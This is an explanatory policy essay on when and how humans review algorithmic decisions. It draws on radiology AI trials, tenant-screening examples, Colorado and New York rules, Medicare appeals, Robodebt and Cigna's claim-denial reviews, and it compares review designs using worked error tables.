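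"Second reader" has another meaning in breast screening, where two radiologists often read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviews thirteen publications and sorts the AI's role into three types. The AI can be an independent second reader, decide how many people read the image, or mark the image for people who keep full authority. Only the third role resembles the letting agent's position, but it does not specify whether the radiologist looks at the image before seeing the marks. So a trial in which AI works well as an independent reader would not show that radiologists should see its marks early.

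*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* has a design closer to the review of a finished decision. Four radiologists examined the mammograms of 220 women with a first reader's marks already on them, and could validate, dismiss or add marks. The first reader was either an AI or another radiologist, and for half the cases the reviewers knew which. This design can show whether people treat an AI's work differently from a colleague's, but not whether they would have done better by looking at the unmarked images first, since the marks were always there.

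### What human-first decisions cost

Judging first takes extra time in some settings but not in others. The veterinary radiologists averaged a little over three minutes per image in either order, although individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference. In the trial with doctors, those who judged first averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who used the AI from the start, a difference that was not statistically significant. But six of the doctors assigned to judge first had not always followed the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Excluding them raised the average for judging first to 723 seconds, 92 more than for doctors who used the AI from the start. An agent who spent an extra 92 seconds on each of forty files would need about another hour.

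Ignored advice is probably the bigger problem when the tool is good. By the end of the veterinary experiment, the radiologists who judged first still disagreed with the AI on about 11% of findings, and the AI was about four percentage points more accurate than they were. Each abnormality was either present or absent, so one side was right in every disagreement, and the AI must have been right in roughly two-thirds of them, judged by the majority vote of the experts who had labelled the images. The radiologists seldom changed their answers, whether the AI was right or wrong.

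People also tend to like these designs less. The radiologists who judged first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw its findings immediately, and felt it slowed them down more. In the experiment with meals, people rated the forcing designs as more complex. Participants who trusted the AI more and liked their design better also did worse when the AI was wrong, so an employer who let staff choose their favourite design could easily end up with the one on which they catch the fewest errors. Buçinca and colleagues also warn of an inequality, because their designs gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to people who don't.

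When the tool is a language model, the person's first judgment can influence its output. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the doctors had pasted those answers into the same conversation. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI had not seen a doctor's answers, its analysis overlapped this fully with doctors' first answers in only 3% of cases. The doctors who judged first may therefore have received their own ideas back as a second opinion. An organisation can avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the person's view, and hiding the result until the person has finished judging.

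### Keeping the two judgments separate

People may abandon a good first judgment or cling to a bad one, so an organisation could take the final choice away from them when they disagree with the tool. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person judge first, the AI then give a second opinion, and someone else examine any disagreement. Screening programmes already do something similar when two people read an image independently and a third settles their differences. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tests a version of this at a hospital in Seoul, with an AI replacing one of the first two readers of eye photographs.

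A side-by-side decision can also lead to a second opinion, but only if the person asks for one. When veterinary radiologists reported a critical abnormality that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its findings from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had judged first. Some radiologists never asked for one. Software that compares the recorded judgment with the output could send every such disagreement to a colleague automatically.

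A landlord could pay a second agent to read only the files on which the first agent and the tool disagree. The second agent should probably read each file before learning what either concluded, to avoid being anchored by their conclusions. The second agent would still miss any error that the first agent and the tool share, such as both counting an eviction record that belongs to someone else.

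## What review after the decision catches and misses

A second agent who settles a disagreement before the landlord replies has only the information the landlord already holds. A review after the rejection can also consider the applicant's response, perhaps with the letters from two previous landlords, but by then someone else may have the flat. The value of this later review also depends heavily on which decisions are reviewed.

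### Every case, a sample, or on request

A landlord could have a second person reread every file after the letters have gone out. This can uncover mistakes that nobody complains about, such as accepting a tenant who should have been turned down. Rereading takes about as much time as having the first agent read everything. A reviewer with forty finished files to clear before lunch is as rushed as the agent was, and may let a decision stand because changing it takes more work.

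Reviewing a sample takes less work but corrects few individual cases. Suppose that a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 applications, and a reviewer who can recognise them checks 100 files at random. On average the reviewer finds 10 errors, and the other 90 stand. But the landlord gets a rough estimate of the tool's error rate, probably within six percentage points of the truth. Sampling also tends to expose repeated faults. If the tool recorded a dropped eviction case as a lost one in 20 of the 1,000 files, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them, and the landlord can then search for the rest.

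Review on request takes the least work because only people who object get a review. They often know exactly which fact is wrong. But someone the tool wrongly accepted has no reason to ask for a review, and many refused applicants won't ask. They may not know about the score, have found another flat, or not expect to win.

### Why a later reviewer might do better

*The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who also chaired California's privacy agency, makes the legal case for review on request. American proposals had focused on governing AI systems in advance and as a whole. Kaminski and Urban argue that people also need an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, the principle that a government must give people notice and a hearing before it takes something important from them.

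A later reviewer can be someone other than the agent, with less reason to defend the rejection. More importantly, the reviewer can hear from the applicant, who may have evidence that is missing from the file. Mary Louis had such evidence, but the management company took no appeals. The reviewer can also spend longer on each case. If one in ten refused applicants appeals, a landlord can spend ten times as long on each appeal as it could on each refusal, for the same wages.

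Someone who handles appeals from all of a landlord's buildings may also notice that one screening company keeps attaching the wrong person's records. But appeals are a poor guide to how common a fault is, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. If one group of applicants rarely appeals, the tool may seem to treat that group well.

Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by how precisely the law sets out the procedure and whether it also gives people substantive grounds for winning. Article 22 of the GDPR grants a right to contest but hardly describes how to use it. Colorado's new rules describe the procedure in much more detail but give applicants few substantive grounds, so a landlord could follow the procedure perfectly and still count a dropped eviction case against the applicant.

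### Colorado's right to a human review

Colorado's 2026 Act gives people a right to human review, to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, be able to override the decision, consider primary evidence and not default to the tool's output. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that the reviewer must also have access to information about the tool's inputs, limitations and principal factors.

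According to Staney, under the attorney general's rules adopted in November, an organisation has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review, and AI "may not assist". The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, contained all three requirements. It also contained detailed standards for independence and training, which the department may have changed since.

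The August draft required that, "whenever feasible", the reviewer be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the organisation had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Training had to cover accuracy and objectivity, the information the tool uses, and enough of the subject for the reviewer to recognise when more evidence would help. A large letting company could meet these standards, but a landlord with a dozen flats might have nobody independent to do the review.

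Crenshaw objected in October that the revised draft was still more prescriptive than the statute, which Crenshaw said required only a trained reviewer with authority to override. That description omits the statute's duty to consider primary evidence and its ban on defaulting to the output. The objection is fairer when applied to the draft's rules on independence and retaliation, which are not among the conditions that Marmor and colleagues list.

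The August draft distinguished between two kinds of complaint. If the tool seemed to have malfunctioned, the organisation could fix it and run the decision again. If the tool had used the wrong factors or lacked important information, the reviewer would probably have to consider new evidence from the applicant. In one example, which closely resembles the dropped eviction case, a property company declines to renew a lease because its tool counted the tenant's alleged rule violations, although an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the tool again would not help because it would still lack the investigation's outcome, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence.

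In a less generous example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card because of a low credit score. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended and confirms the refusal, but does not have to examine the underlying evidence. This may be sensible for a shop card, but a similar check of a tenant score would only confirm that the tenant's score of 52 was below the cutoff of 60.

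The ban on AI help is also harder to apply than it looks. A landlord can't have a chatbot write the review, but the draft let reviewers rerun a corrected tool after a malfunction. Presumably the tool may then remake the decision, but a person must decide whether the new result resolves the complaint.

#### When an organisation can decline

The draft listed seven factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, whether anyone can reverse it, the value of looking at primary evidence, the cost, and the organisation's size. An organisation that declined to review a decision would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was not commercially reasonable. For a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable unless it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the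 outcome. It treated the refusal to renew a lease as such a denial, so the presumption would favour renters.

Timing is a bigger problem for rejected applicants. Under the draft, organisations were to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". A landlord can let a sitting tenant stay for another 45 days, but is unlikely to keep an empty flat off the market that long for a rejected applicant.

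#### Knowing what to challenge

An applicant also needs to know why the landlord rejected them. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of comments that graduate student Kerry Thornhill sent to the department, gives an example from hiring. An applicant told only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to check, but one told that the employer's records showed four months of relevant experience, when the job required twelve, can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement.

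The August draft would have helped here, because a rejection notice based on a score would have had to disclose the score and the data behind it. Applicants could also have requested all the personal data used in the decision, including the tool's output. Crenshaw wanted organisations to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, partly because people might use the score to work out how a proprietary model operates. That is a reasonable worry about fraud, but a category such as "rental history" would not tell an applicant that the problem was a four-year-old eviction case.

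The draft's provisions on wrong records were stronger. If a landlord had obtained a record from someone else and had no documents to support it, the applicant's word that it was wrong would be enough. The applicant could then make the landlord decide again with the corrected data. But the landlord would only have to correct its own systems. To stop the next landlord from receiving the same record, the applicant would also have to dispute it with the screening company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

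California's rules provide appeals less reliably, because a business can let people opt out of the tool instead. Zweifel-Keegan adds that an employer doesn't have to offer either an appeal or an opt-out if it uses a hiring tool only to assess people's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

### How often people appeal, and what happens

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, America's health insurance for older and some disabled people. Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. In 2024 they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total, according to the American Hospital Association's summary, *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients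 and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

These appeal figures cover denials of every kind, many of which presumably involved no algorithm, so they can't show how often an algorithm was wrong.

The reversal rate covers only the denials that people appealed, so it does not show that four-fifths of all denials were mistakes. People appealed 11.5% of denials and won 80.7% of those appeals, which means that insurers reversed about 9% of all denials on appeal and upheld about 2%. Nobody appealed the other 88.5%. If every patient had appealed, the share of denials reversed could have been anywhere from 9% to 98%. The true figure is probably well inside that range, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case,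 but the data do not show where.

A reversal also does not prove that the first decision was unreasonable. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. The first reviewer may have been right on the file they had, and the appeal may have succeeded because the missing documents arrived. The same could happen to a letting agent who never received the letters from previous landlords.

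The newer KFF report covers standard requests to the largest insurers in 2025, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for 2024. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The rate was 47% for privately managed Medicaid plans, which mostly serve people on low incomes, and 43% for plans on the federal insurance marketplace. Within Medicare Advantage, Kaiser Permanente reversed 40% and Centene more than 90%. A high rate could mean that an insurer denies too much at first, reviews appeals generously, or receives poor paperwork.

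The difference between markets may arise because a Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, while the other two markets have no automatic outside review. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this requirement gives insurers a reason to check more carefully at the first appeal. The explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the possibility of outside review might also improve the work of a landlord's internal reviewer.

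### When the fault outlasts the appeals

People can lose the right to appeal a decision before they learn of it, as some did under Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MIDAS. Between 2013 and 2015, the software sent questionnaires to claimants' online accounts, which many had stopped checking after they found work. Those who did not answer within ten days could face a finding of fraud, a demand for repayment, a penalty of four times that amount, and interest. Some first heard about the accusation when the state seized their tax refund or wages, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

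The audit that found most of MIDAS's automated accusations wrong was a review after the fact, and it caught errors that individual appeals had missed. It could not undo the damage people had already suffered. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

In Australia, some people won appeals against the welfare debt scheme known as Robodebt, but the government kept using the same faulty method. The scheme compared the income that people had reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records, which the software often spread evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 every fortnight, so an honest claimant appears to have hidden A$13,000. Staff had previously checked such differences with employers, but Robodebt left recipients to disprove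 the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government could have appealed to a level of the tribunal that published its decisions, but it did not, and the scheme continued. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in court that a debt raised this way was unlawful. The Federal Court later put the total demanded from some 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion.

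Carney had correctly identified the fault in a ruling more than two years earlier. The ruling did not help people who never appealed, because nothing forced the government to apply the reasoning to their cases. A legislature could require an organisation to search for similar cases once several people have won for the same reason. Colorado's August draft required a written justification for each review, which would at least give an investigator records to search.

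### Reviewers who never hear from the driver

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts the ride-hailing company Uber had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed these cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and the reviewers had not spoken personally with the drivers.

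Without that conversation, the later review lost one of its main advantages. A fraud team sees the unusual trips that triggered the software's warning, but the driver may know that a road closure or a passenger's request explains them. If the team never asks the driver, it works from much the same inputs as the software, no matter how late it reviews the case.

In the Ola case, the court held that a fraud probability score and an earnings profile used to allocate rides involved automated decisions about drivers. It required the companies to explain the main factors behind such decisions so that drivers could check them. The drivers eventually got better information, but their cases had begun in 2020. Few people who lose access to work can wait that long for a court to establish their right to challenge the decision.

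### A worked comparison

The numbers in this comparison are hypothetical. A tool decides 1,000 applications and makes 100 errors, refusing 50 good tenants and accepting 50 bad ones. Its other 200 refusals and 700 acceptances are correct.

If 10% of refused applicants appeal, 5 of the 50 wrongly refused applicants do. If 80% of those 5 appeals succeed, the reviewer corrects 4 errors. Another 20 applicants appeal correct refusals, and the reviewer wrongly accepts one of them.

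In the side-by-side decision, agents correct 40% of wrong outputs and overturn 3% of correct ones, as in the earlier example of overrides. To isolate the effect of timing, this example uses the same rates for people who later review every case or every refusal. Appeals have a higher success rate because applicants can point to the mistake and send evidence.

| Arrangement | Files a person reads | Wrongful refusals left | Wrongful acceptances left | Total errors left |
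|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Side-by-side decision in every case | 1,000 | 51 | 36 | 87 |
| Later review of every case | 1,000 | 51 | 36 | 87 |
| Later review of every refusal | 250 | 30 | 56 | 86 |
| Review on request | 25 | 46 | 51 | 97 |

The side-by-side decision makes far fewer errors in total than review on request, but it leaves one more good tenant without a flat than the tool alone. The agents accept 20 good tenants whom the tool wrongly refused and turn down 21 whom it rightly accepted. They are usually right about good tenants, but they see 700 correct acceptances that they could wrongly overturn and only 50 wrongful refusals that they could correct.

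Reviewing only the refusals avoids this problem and takes a quarter of the reading. A landlord could also do this before sending any letters, by letting the software accept applicants and having an agent read the file for each proposed refusal. The totals would be the same as if the agent reviewed every refusal later, and nobody would have to wait. At these rates, the number of errors depends more on which files the agent reads than on when the agent reads them.

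#### Delay and harm already done

The table treats a late correction as if it were as good as an early one. It also assumes that the landlord can reverse an acceptance, which is rarely possible once the tenant has signed a lease. To allow for delay in refusals, let *r* be the share of wrongful refusals that get a review, *s* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *t* the share of corrections that arrive in time. The number of wrongly refused tenants who actually get the flat is then:

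50 · *r* · *s* · *t*

If half the corrections come too late to help, review on request helps 2 people (50 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5). Reviewing every refusal afterward helps 10, and having an agent read the same files before the letters go out helps 20.

The value of a late correction depends on the decision. A welfare agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, although the claimant may have fallen behind on rent in the meantime. A landlord can offer a rejected applicant the next vacancy, but an employer may not have another job to offer. Delay matters less when an organisation can suspend the decision during the review, which Colorado's draft called for where possible.

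#### Rates that would change the ranking

Review on request produces fewer total errors than the side-by-side decision when more than about 43% of refused applicants appeal, assuming the other rates stay the same. That is nearly four times the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, where the stakes are often high and a doctor can help with the appeal.

For good tenants who want a flat, the ranking is more sensitive to the agents' judgment. If agents overturn 3% of correct outputs, review on request leaves out fewer of these tenants than making a side-by-side decision in every case, not counting delay. If agents overturn fewer than about 2.3%, side-by-side decisions leave out fewer.

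A late review of every refusal can also do better than an early one if the reviewer is good enough. An agent who reads proposed refusals before the letters go out corrects 40% of the wrongful ones in time. If only half the later corrections arrive in time, a later reviewer would have to correct more than 80% of wrongful refusals to do better. This might be achievable when applicants send documents that settle the matter, but it is unlikely when the reviewer has to forecast whether someone will pay the rent. Under the same conditions, review on request could correct at most 40% in time, even if every wrongly refused applicant appealed, because the reviewer accepts only 80% of sound appeals and half of those corrections come too late.

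### Reasons to require both

Early and later review can catch different mistakes. Even if the agent caught every mistake visible in the file, a later reviewer who hears from the applicant could still correct some of the others.

Later review can also correct mistakes the agents introduced. In the worked comparison, the side-by-side decision leaves 51 wrongful refusals, and the agents caused 21 of them. If the same share of people appealed and succeeded, later review would correct about 4 of the 51. That is a small gain, but also reviewing a sample of the agents' decisions could show why they keep turning down good tenants.

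A human-involvement exemption can remove this second check. Under both Article 22 and Colorado's Act, an applicant can lose the right to a later review if the agent reads carefully the first time, even if the agent reads only the tool's inputs.

A law can provide for human review both before and after a decision. Canada's directive, which leaves high-impact federal decisions to a human, also requires departments to tell people about any available way to challenge them. For private landlords, a legislature could require an agent to read the file before a score leads to a refusal, and let the applicant ask a different person to review the refusal. The agent would mostly read the minority of applications that the tool flags for refusal, and the second reviewer would see only the cases in which someone objects.

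## Can regulators tell real involvement from a formality?

A rule that an agent must read the file before refusing an application helps applicants only if someone can check that the agent read it. The same is true of an exemption that depends on a person's involvement. Critics predict that firms will declare themselves exempt. Evidence on this comes from New York, Britain, and a few organisations whose internal records became public.

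### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to assess job applicants or employees up for promotion.

An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and publish a summary of the results. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, or how highly it scores them. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. The law does not require the employer to act on a bad result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

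The employer has these duties only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The rules from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the law, list three ways for a tool to qualify:

- The employer relies solely on a simplified output, such as a score or ranking.
- The employer considers other criteria too, but gives the output more weight than any of them.
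- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the rules cover screening at any stage. An employer therefore can't avoid them by having a person choose among the finalists.

A manager who sees a score next to an applicant's CV may be using a covered tool, depending on how much the score counts. The second part of the definition does not apply if the score counts for 49% of the decision and an interview for 51%, but it does apply if the score counts for 30% and seven other criteria count for 10% each. Few managers assign percentages like these, so in most offices whether the tool is covered depends on how the employer describes its process. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers could use identical software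 and only one would owe its applicants an audit.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, 14 had published an audit.

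The researchers call this "null compliance" rather than mass disobedience, because an employer may have no visible audit for lawful or unlawful reasons, and the public can't tell which apply. The employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its managers rely on the tool too little for the law to apply. It might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit that it has chosen to withhold. It might also have sent its notices by email, or put the audit on a page that the students never found.

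The 14 published audits don't show what share of the employers that owed an audit published one, because the number using a covered tool is unknown. If 10% of the 267 employers used one, about 27 owed an audit and roughly half of those published it. If 50% did, only about one in ten of those that owed an audit published it.

Consumer Reports, a consumer group, emailed the employers to check the results. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one said it had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York. These answers are the most direct evidence on whether employers exempt themselves, but there are few of them, and some of the 23 may have had no tool to exempt.

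Employers' public statements suggest that at least a few treated a person's involvement as an exemption, and that some misread how much involvement the rules require. Some told job seekers that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but the law also covers a tool that has the most weight in a decision. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

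Employers had another reason not to publish their audits. The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, which compare one group's selection rate or score with that of the most favoured group. Only nine were under 0.8, the level below which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. Yet people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. An employer with a bad result might prefer a city fine of up to $1,500 a day to a discrimination lawsuit. The vague definition also protects that employer, because no outsider can show that its tool was covered.

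*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits up to early November 2024. That total is more encouraging, but it also lacks a denominator.

*Null Compliance* suggests covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would make a missing audit much easier to interpret. But it would also remove an incentive for employers to rely less on their tools, and the researchers acknowledge that this incentive may be a benefit of the present rule.

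### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints. It instructs complainants to give the name and type of the tool, which applicants are unlikely to know if they received no notice. The Comptroller's staff also tested the city's 311 helpline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one tester was told to take the complaint to the employer.

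The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies had published audits, so this comparison of audit quality leaves out employers that published none. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, and promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. Most test calls were misrouted, so the lack of complaints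 is poor evidence of compliance.

New York's experience supports part of the critics' prediction, because employers decided for themselves whether the law applied and hardly anyone checked. It is still unknown how many decided wrongly.

### British employers who thought they were only getting advice

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned more by asking employers how they actually made decisions. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), it gathered evidence between March 2025 and January 2026 from more than 30 employers that agreed to talk to it.

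Most of the employers considered their tools decision support, according to *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report. They pointed out that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates by hand. But the evidence indicated that in practice the employers were making solely automated decisions. Keystone Law's *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI* (2026) quotes a more cautious statement from the report, that many employers were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process.

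Managers with many applications looked closely at the top-scoring candidates and often ignored the rest. In the ICO's case study, a manager can see each candidate's red, amber or green rating alongside their answers, and is trained to review everyone. The manager reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated.

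This manager has a side-by-side screen and is free to ignore the ratings. A firm could truthfully describe the screen and the training to a regulator. The manager also makes real decisions about the green candidates, so an inspector who watched at the right moment would see genuine involvement. But the manager doesn't question the ratings of the candidates who most need that scrutiny.

The ICO looked mainly at large employers, all of them volunteers, and it says "most" without giving a count. Those who volunteered may have been unusually confident that they were following the law, so practice elsewhere could be worse, but this sample can't show whether it is. Zinc, a background-checking company, surveyed 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals and found that 37% automated rejections entirely.

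Employers seem to have believed that a manager's click was enough, and the finding doesn't show that they set out to deceive anyone. But a rejected candidate goes without the safeguards whether the employer made an honest mistake or acted deliberately. The critics' prediction is therefore too narrow, since firms can end up outside the law without trying to escape it.

### Records from Poland, Catalonia and Cigna

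Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software used 24 pieces of information, each worth 0 to 8 points according to GISWatch. Clerks collected much of this information in an interview, so they had met the person and knew the inputs. They could refuse the profile that the software proposed.

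Early statistics showed that clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 profiles, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The main reason was that they lacked time to consider the result in detail, but they also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. A national override rate doesn't show how practice varied between offices. In many, the software effectively decided, while in others the staff treated its profile as one part of a broader assessment.

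Override records may also miss some of the clerks' influence. The clerks had to match each person's account of their main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 set answers. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different answer, and no override would have appeared in the records.

Catalonia's prison tool, RisCanvi, is harder to judge. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, told AlgorithmWatch that the final rating matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). This could be rubber-stamping, but competent officials who work from the same interviews might well agree with the tool most of the time. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts.

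In official data from 2014, about 82% of the prisoners whom the tool rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. Officials could not have known in advance which ones, so agreeing with those ratings was not necessarily careless. A regulator could learn more by using existing records to check which ratings officials changed. An audit by the Spanish firm Dribia, described in Euronews (2024), found that the tool failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. If officials were exercising judgment, their changes should be more common in groups like this, where the tool is known to be weak.

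A regulator should also check that the procedure takes place at all. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 Catalan prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time.

#### The 1.2-second review

The clearest evidence that review was a formality still comes from the insurer Cigna, whose doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published the figures in March 2023. They cover two months of 2022 and add up to about 100 hours of review. Cigna's PxDx system compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code. If the two don't match, a company doctor has to sign the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

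One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, who received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that confirmed he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer reversed the denial seven months after the test. A Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In its full reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code matching that involves no algorithm or AI, and said that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. Cigna said it used the system only after treatment, for about 50 low-cost services, and automatically paid 94% of the claims that went through it. It added that a doctor could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected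 code and that most patients paid nothing extra after a denial.

These are fair points about how much harm the system did, and they suggest that many of the decisions needed little medical judgment. But a company can correctly pay 94% of claims automatically and still give no real review to the other 6%, and Cigna gave no alternative to the 1.2-second figure in its reply. The company had a strong reason to keep the review short, since spending five minutes on each denial would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months.

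The lawsuits that followed show how slowly courts can settle such questions. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some claims against Cigna and let others proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported that the judge also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to keep arguing until March 2027 over whether the case could be a class action.

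### Two offices with the same override rate

The override rate counts good and bad overrides together, though regulators may be tempted to use it as a test because it is easy to calculate and seems to measure independence. Suppose two letting offices each handle 1,000 applications with a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases. Office A corrects 40% of the tool's errors and overturns 3% of its correct outputs. Office B corrects 4% of the errors and overturns 7% of the correct outputs. Both offices override 67 decisions, but 40 of Office A's overrides correct an error, compared with 4 of Office B's.

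| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 40 | 4 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 27 | 63 |
| Total overrides | 67 | 67 |
| Override rate | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 60% | 6% |
| Errors left | 87 | 159 |

Without any overrides, each office would have made 100 errors. Office A's agents reduce that number and Office B's increase it by more than half. Office B would have done slightly better by reversing 67 files chosen at random, which would have left about 154 errors. A regulator who saw only the override rates could not tell the two offices apart.

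A minimum override rate would make things worse, because an office could meet it by reversing a few results without thinking about them. A regulator can still learn something from a very low override rate, because people can't correct more errors than the number of results they override. If the Polish software was wrong in 10% of cases, clerks who overrode 1% of its profiles must have left at least nine-tenths of its errors uncorrected. But if it was wrong in only 1% of cases, the same clerks could have corrected nearly all of them. The regulator needs to know the software's error rate to tell these situations apart.

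Checking a sample of overrides is much more useful. Among 20 overrides from each office, an inspector would expect about 12 good ones in Office A and one in Office B. The inspector would also have to sample the files in which the agents agreed with the tool, because those contain the errors the agents missed. Sampling works when a document can show whether a decision was mistaken, but not for forecasts about rejected applicants.

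### Five better checks

Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer. A regulator could slip 20 test files with wrong scores into each office's ordinary work and require the agents to catch at least four. Office A would fail less than 2% of the time, and Office B would pass less than 1% of the time. At five minutes a file, the test would take an hour and 40 minutes of agents' time in each office. Someone would also have to invent believable applicants.

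Finding out how often agents overturn correct outputs takes more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between overturn rates of 3% and 7% at the usual 5% significance level, the regulator would need around 465 test files with correct outputs per office, or about 39 hours of reading. Without these files, an agent who distrusted every score would pass easily.

If agents record a first judgment before seeing the tool's score, the regulator can look at the cases in which the two disagreed and check which one the final decision followed. If the agent adopted the tool's answer every time, the first judgment was a formality, however carefully written. The main drawbacks are slower work and a change to the software, though an office could limit both by hiding the score at first in only one file out of ten. Agents may also learn to type "accept" for everyone and wait for the score.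 A regulator could spot that by checking whether the first judgments vary with the contents of the files, but would find it harder to notice an agent who had learned to guess the score.

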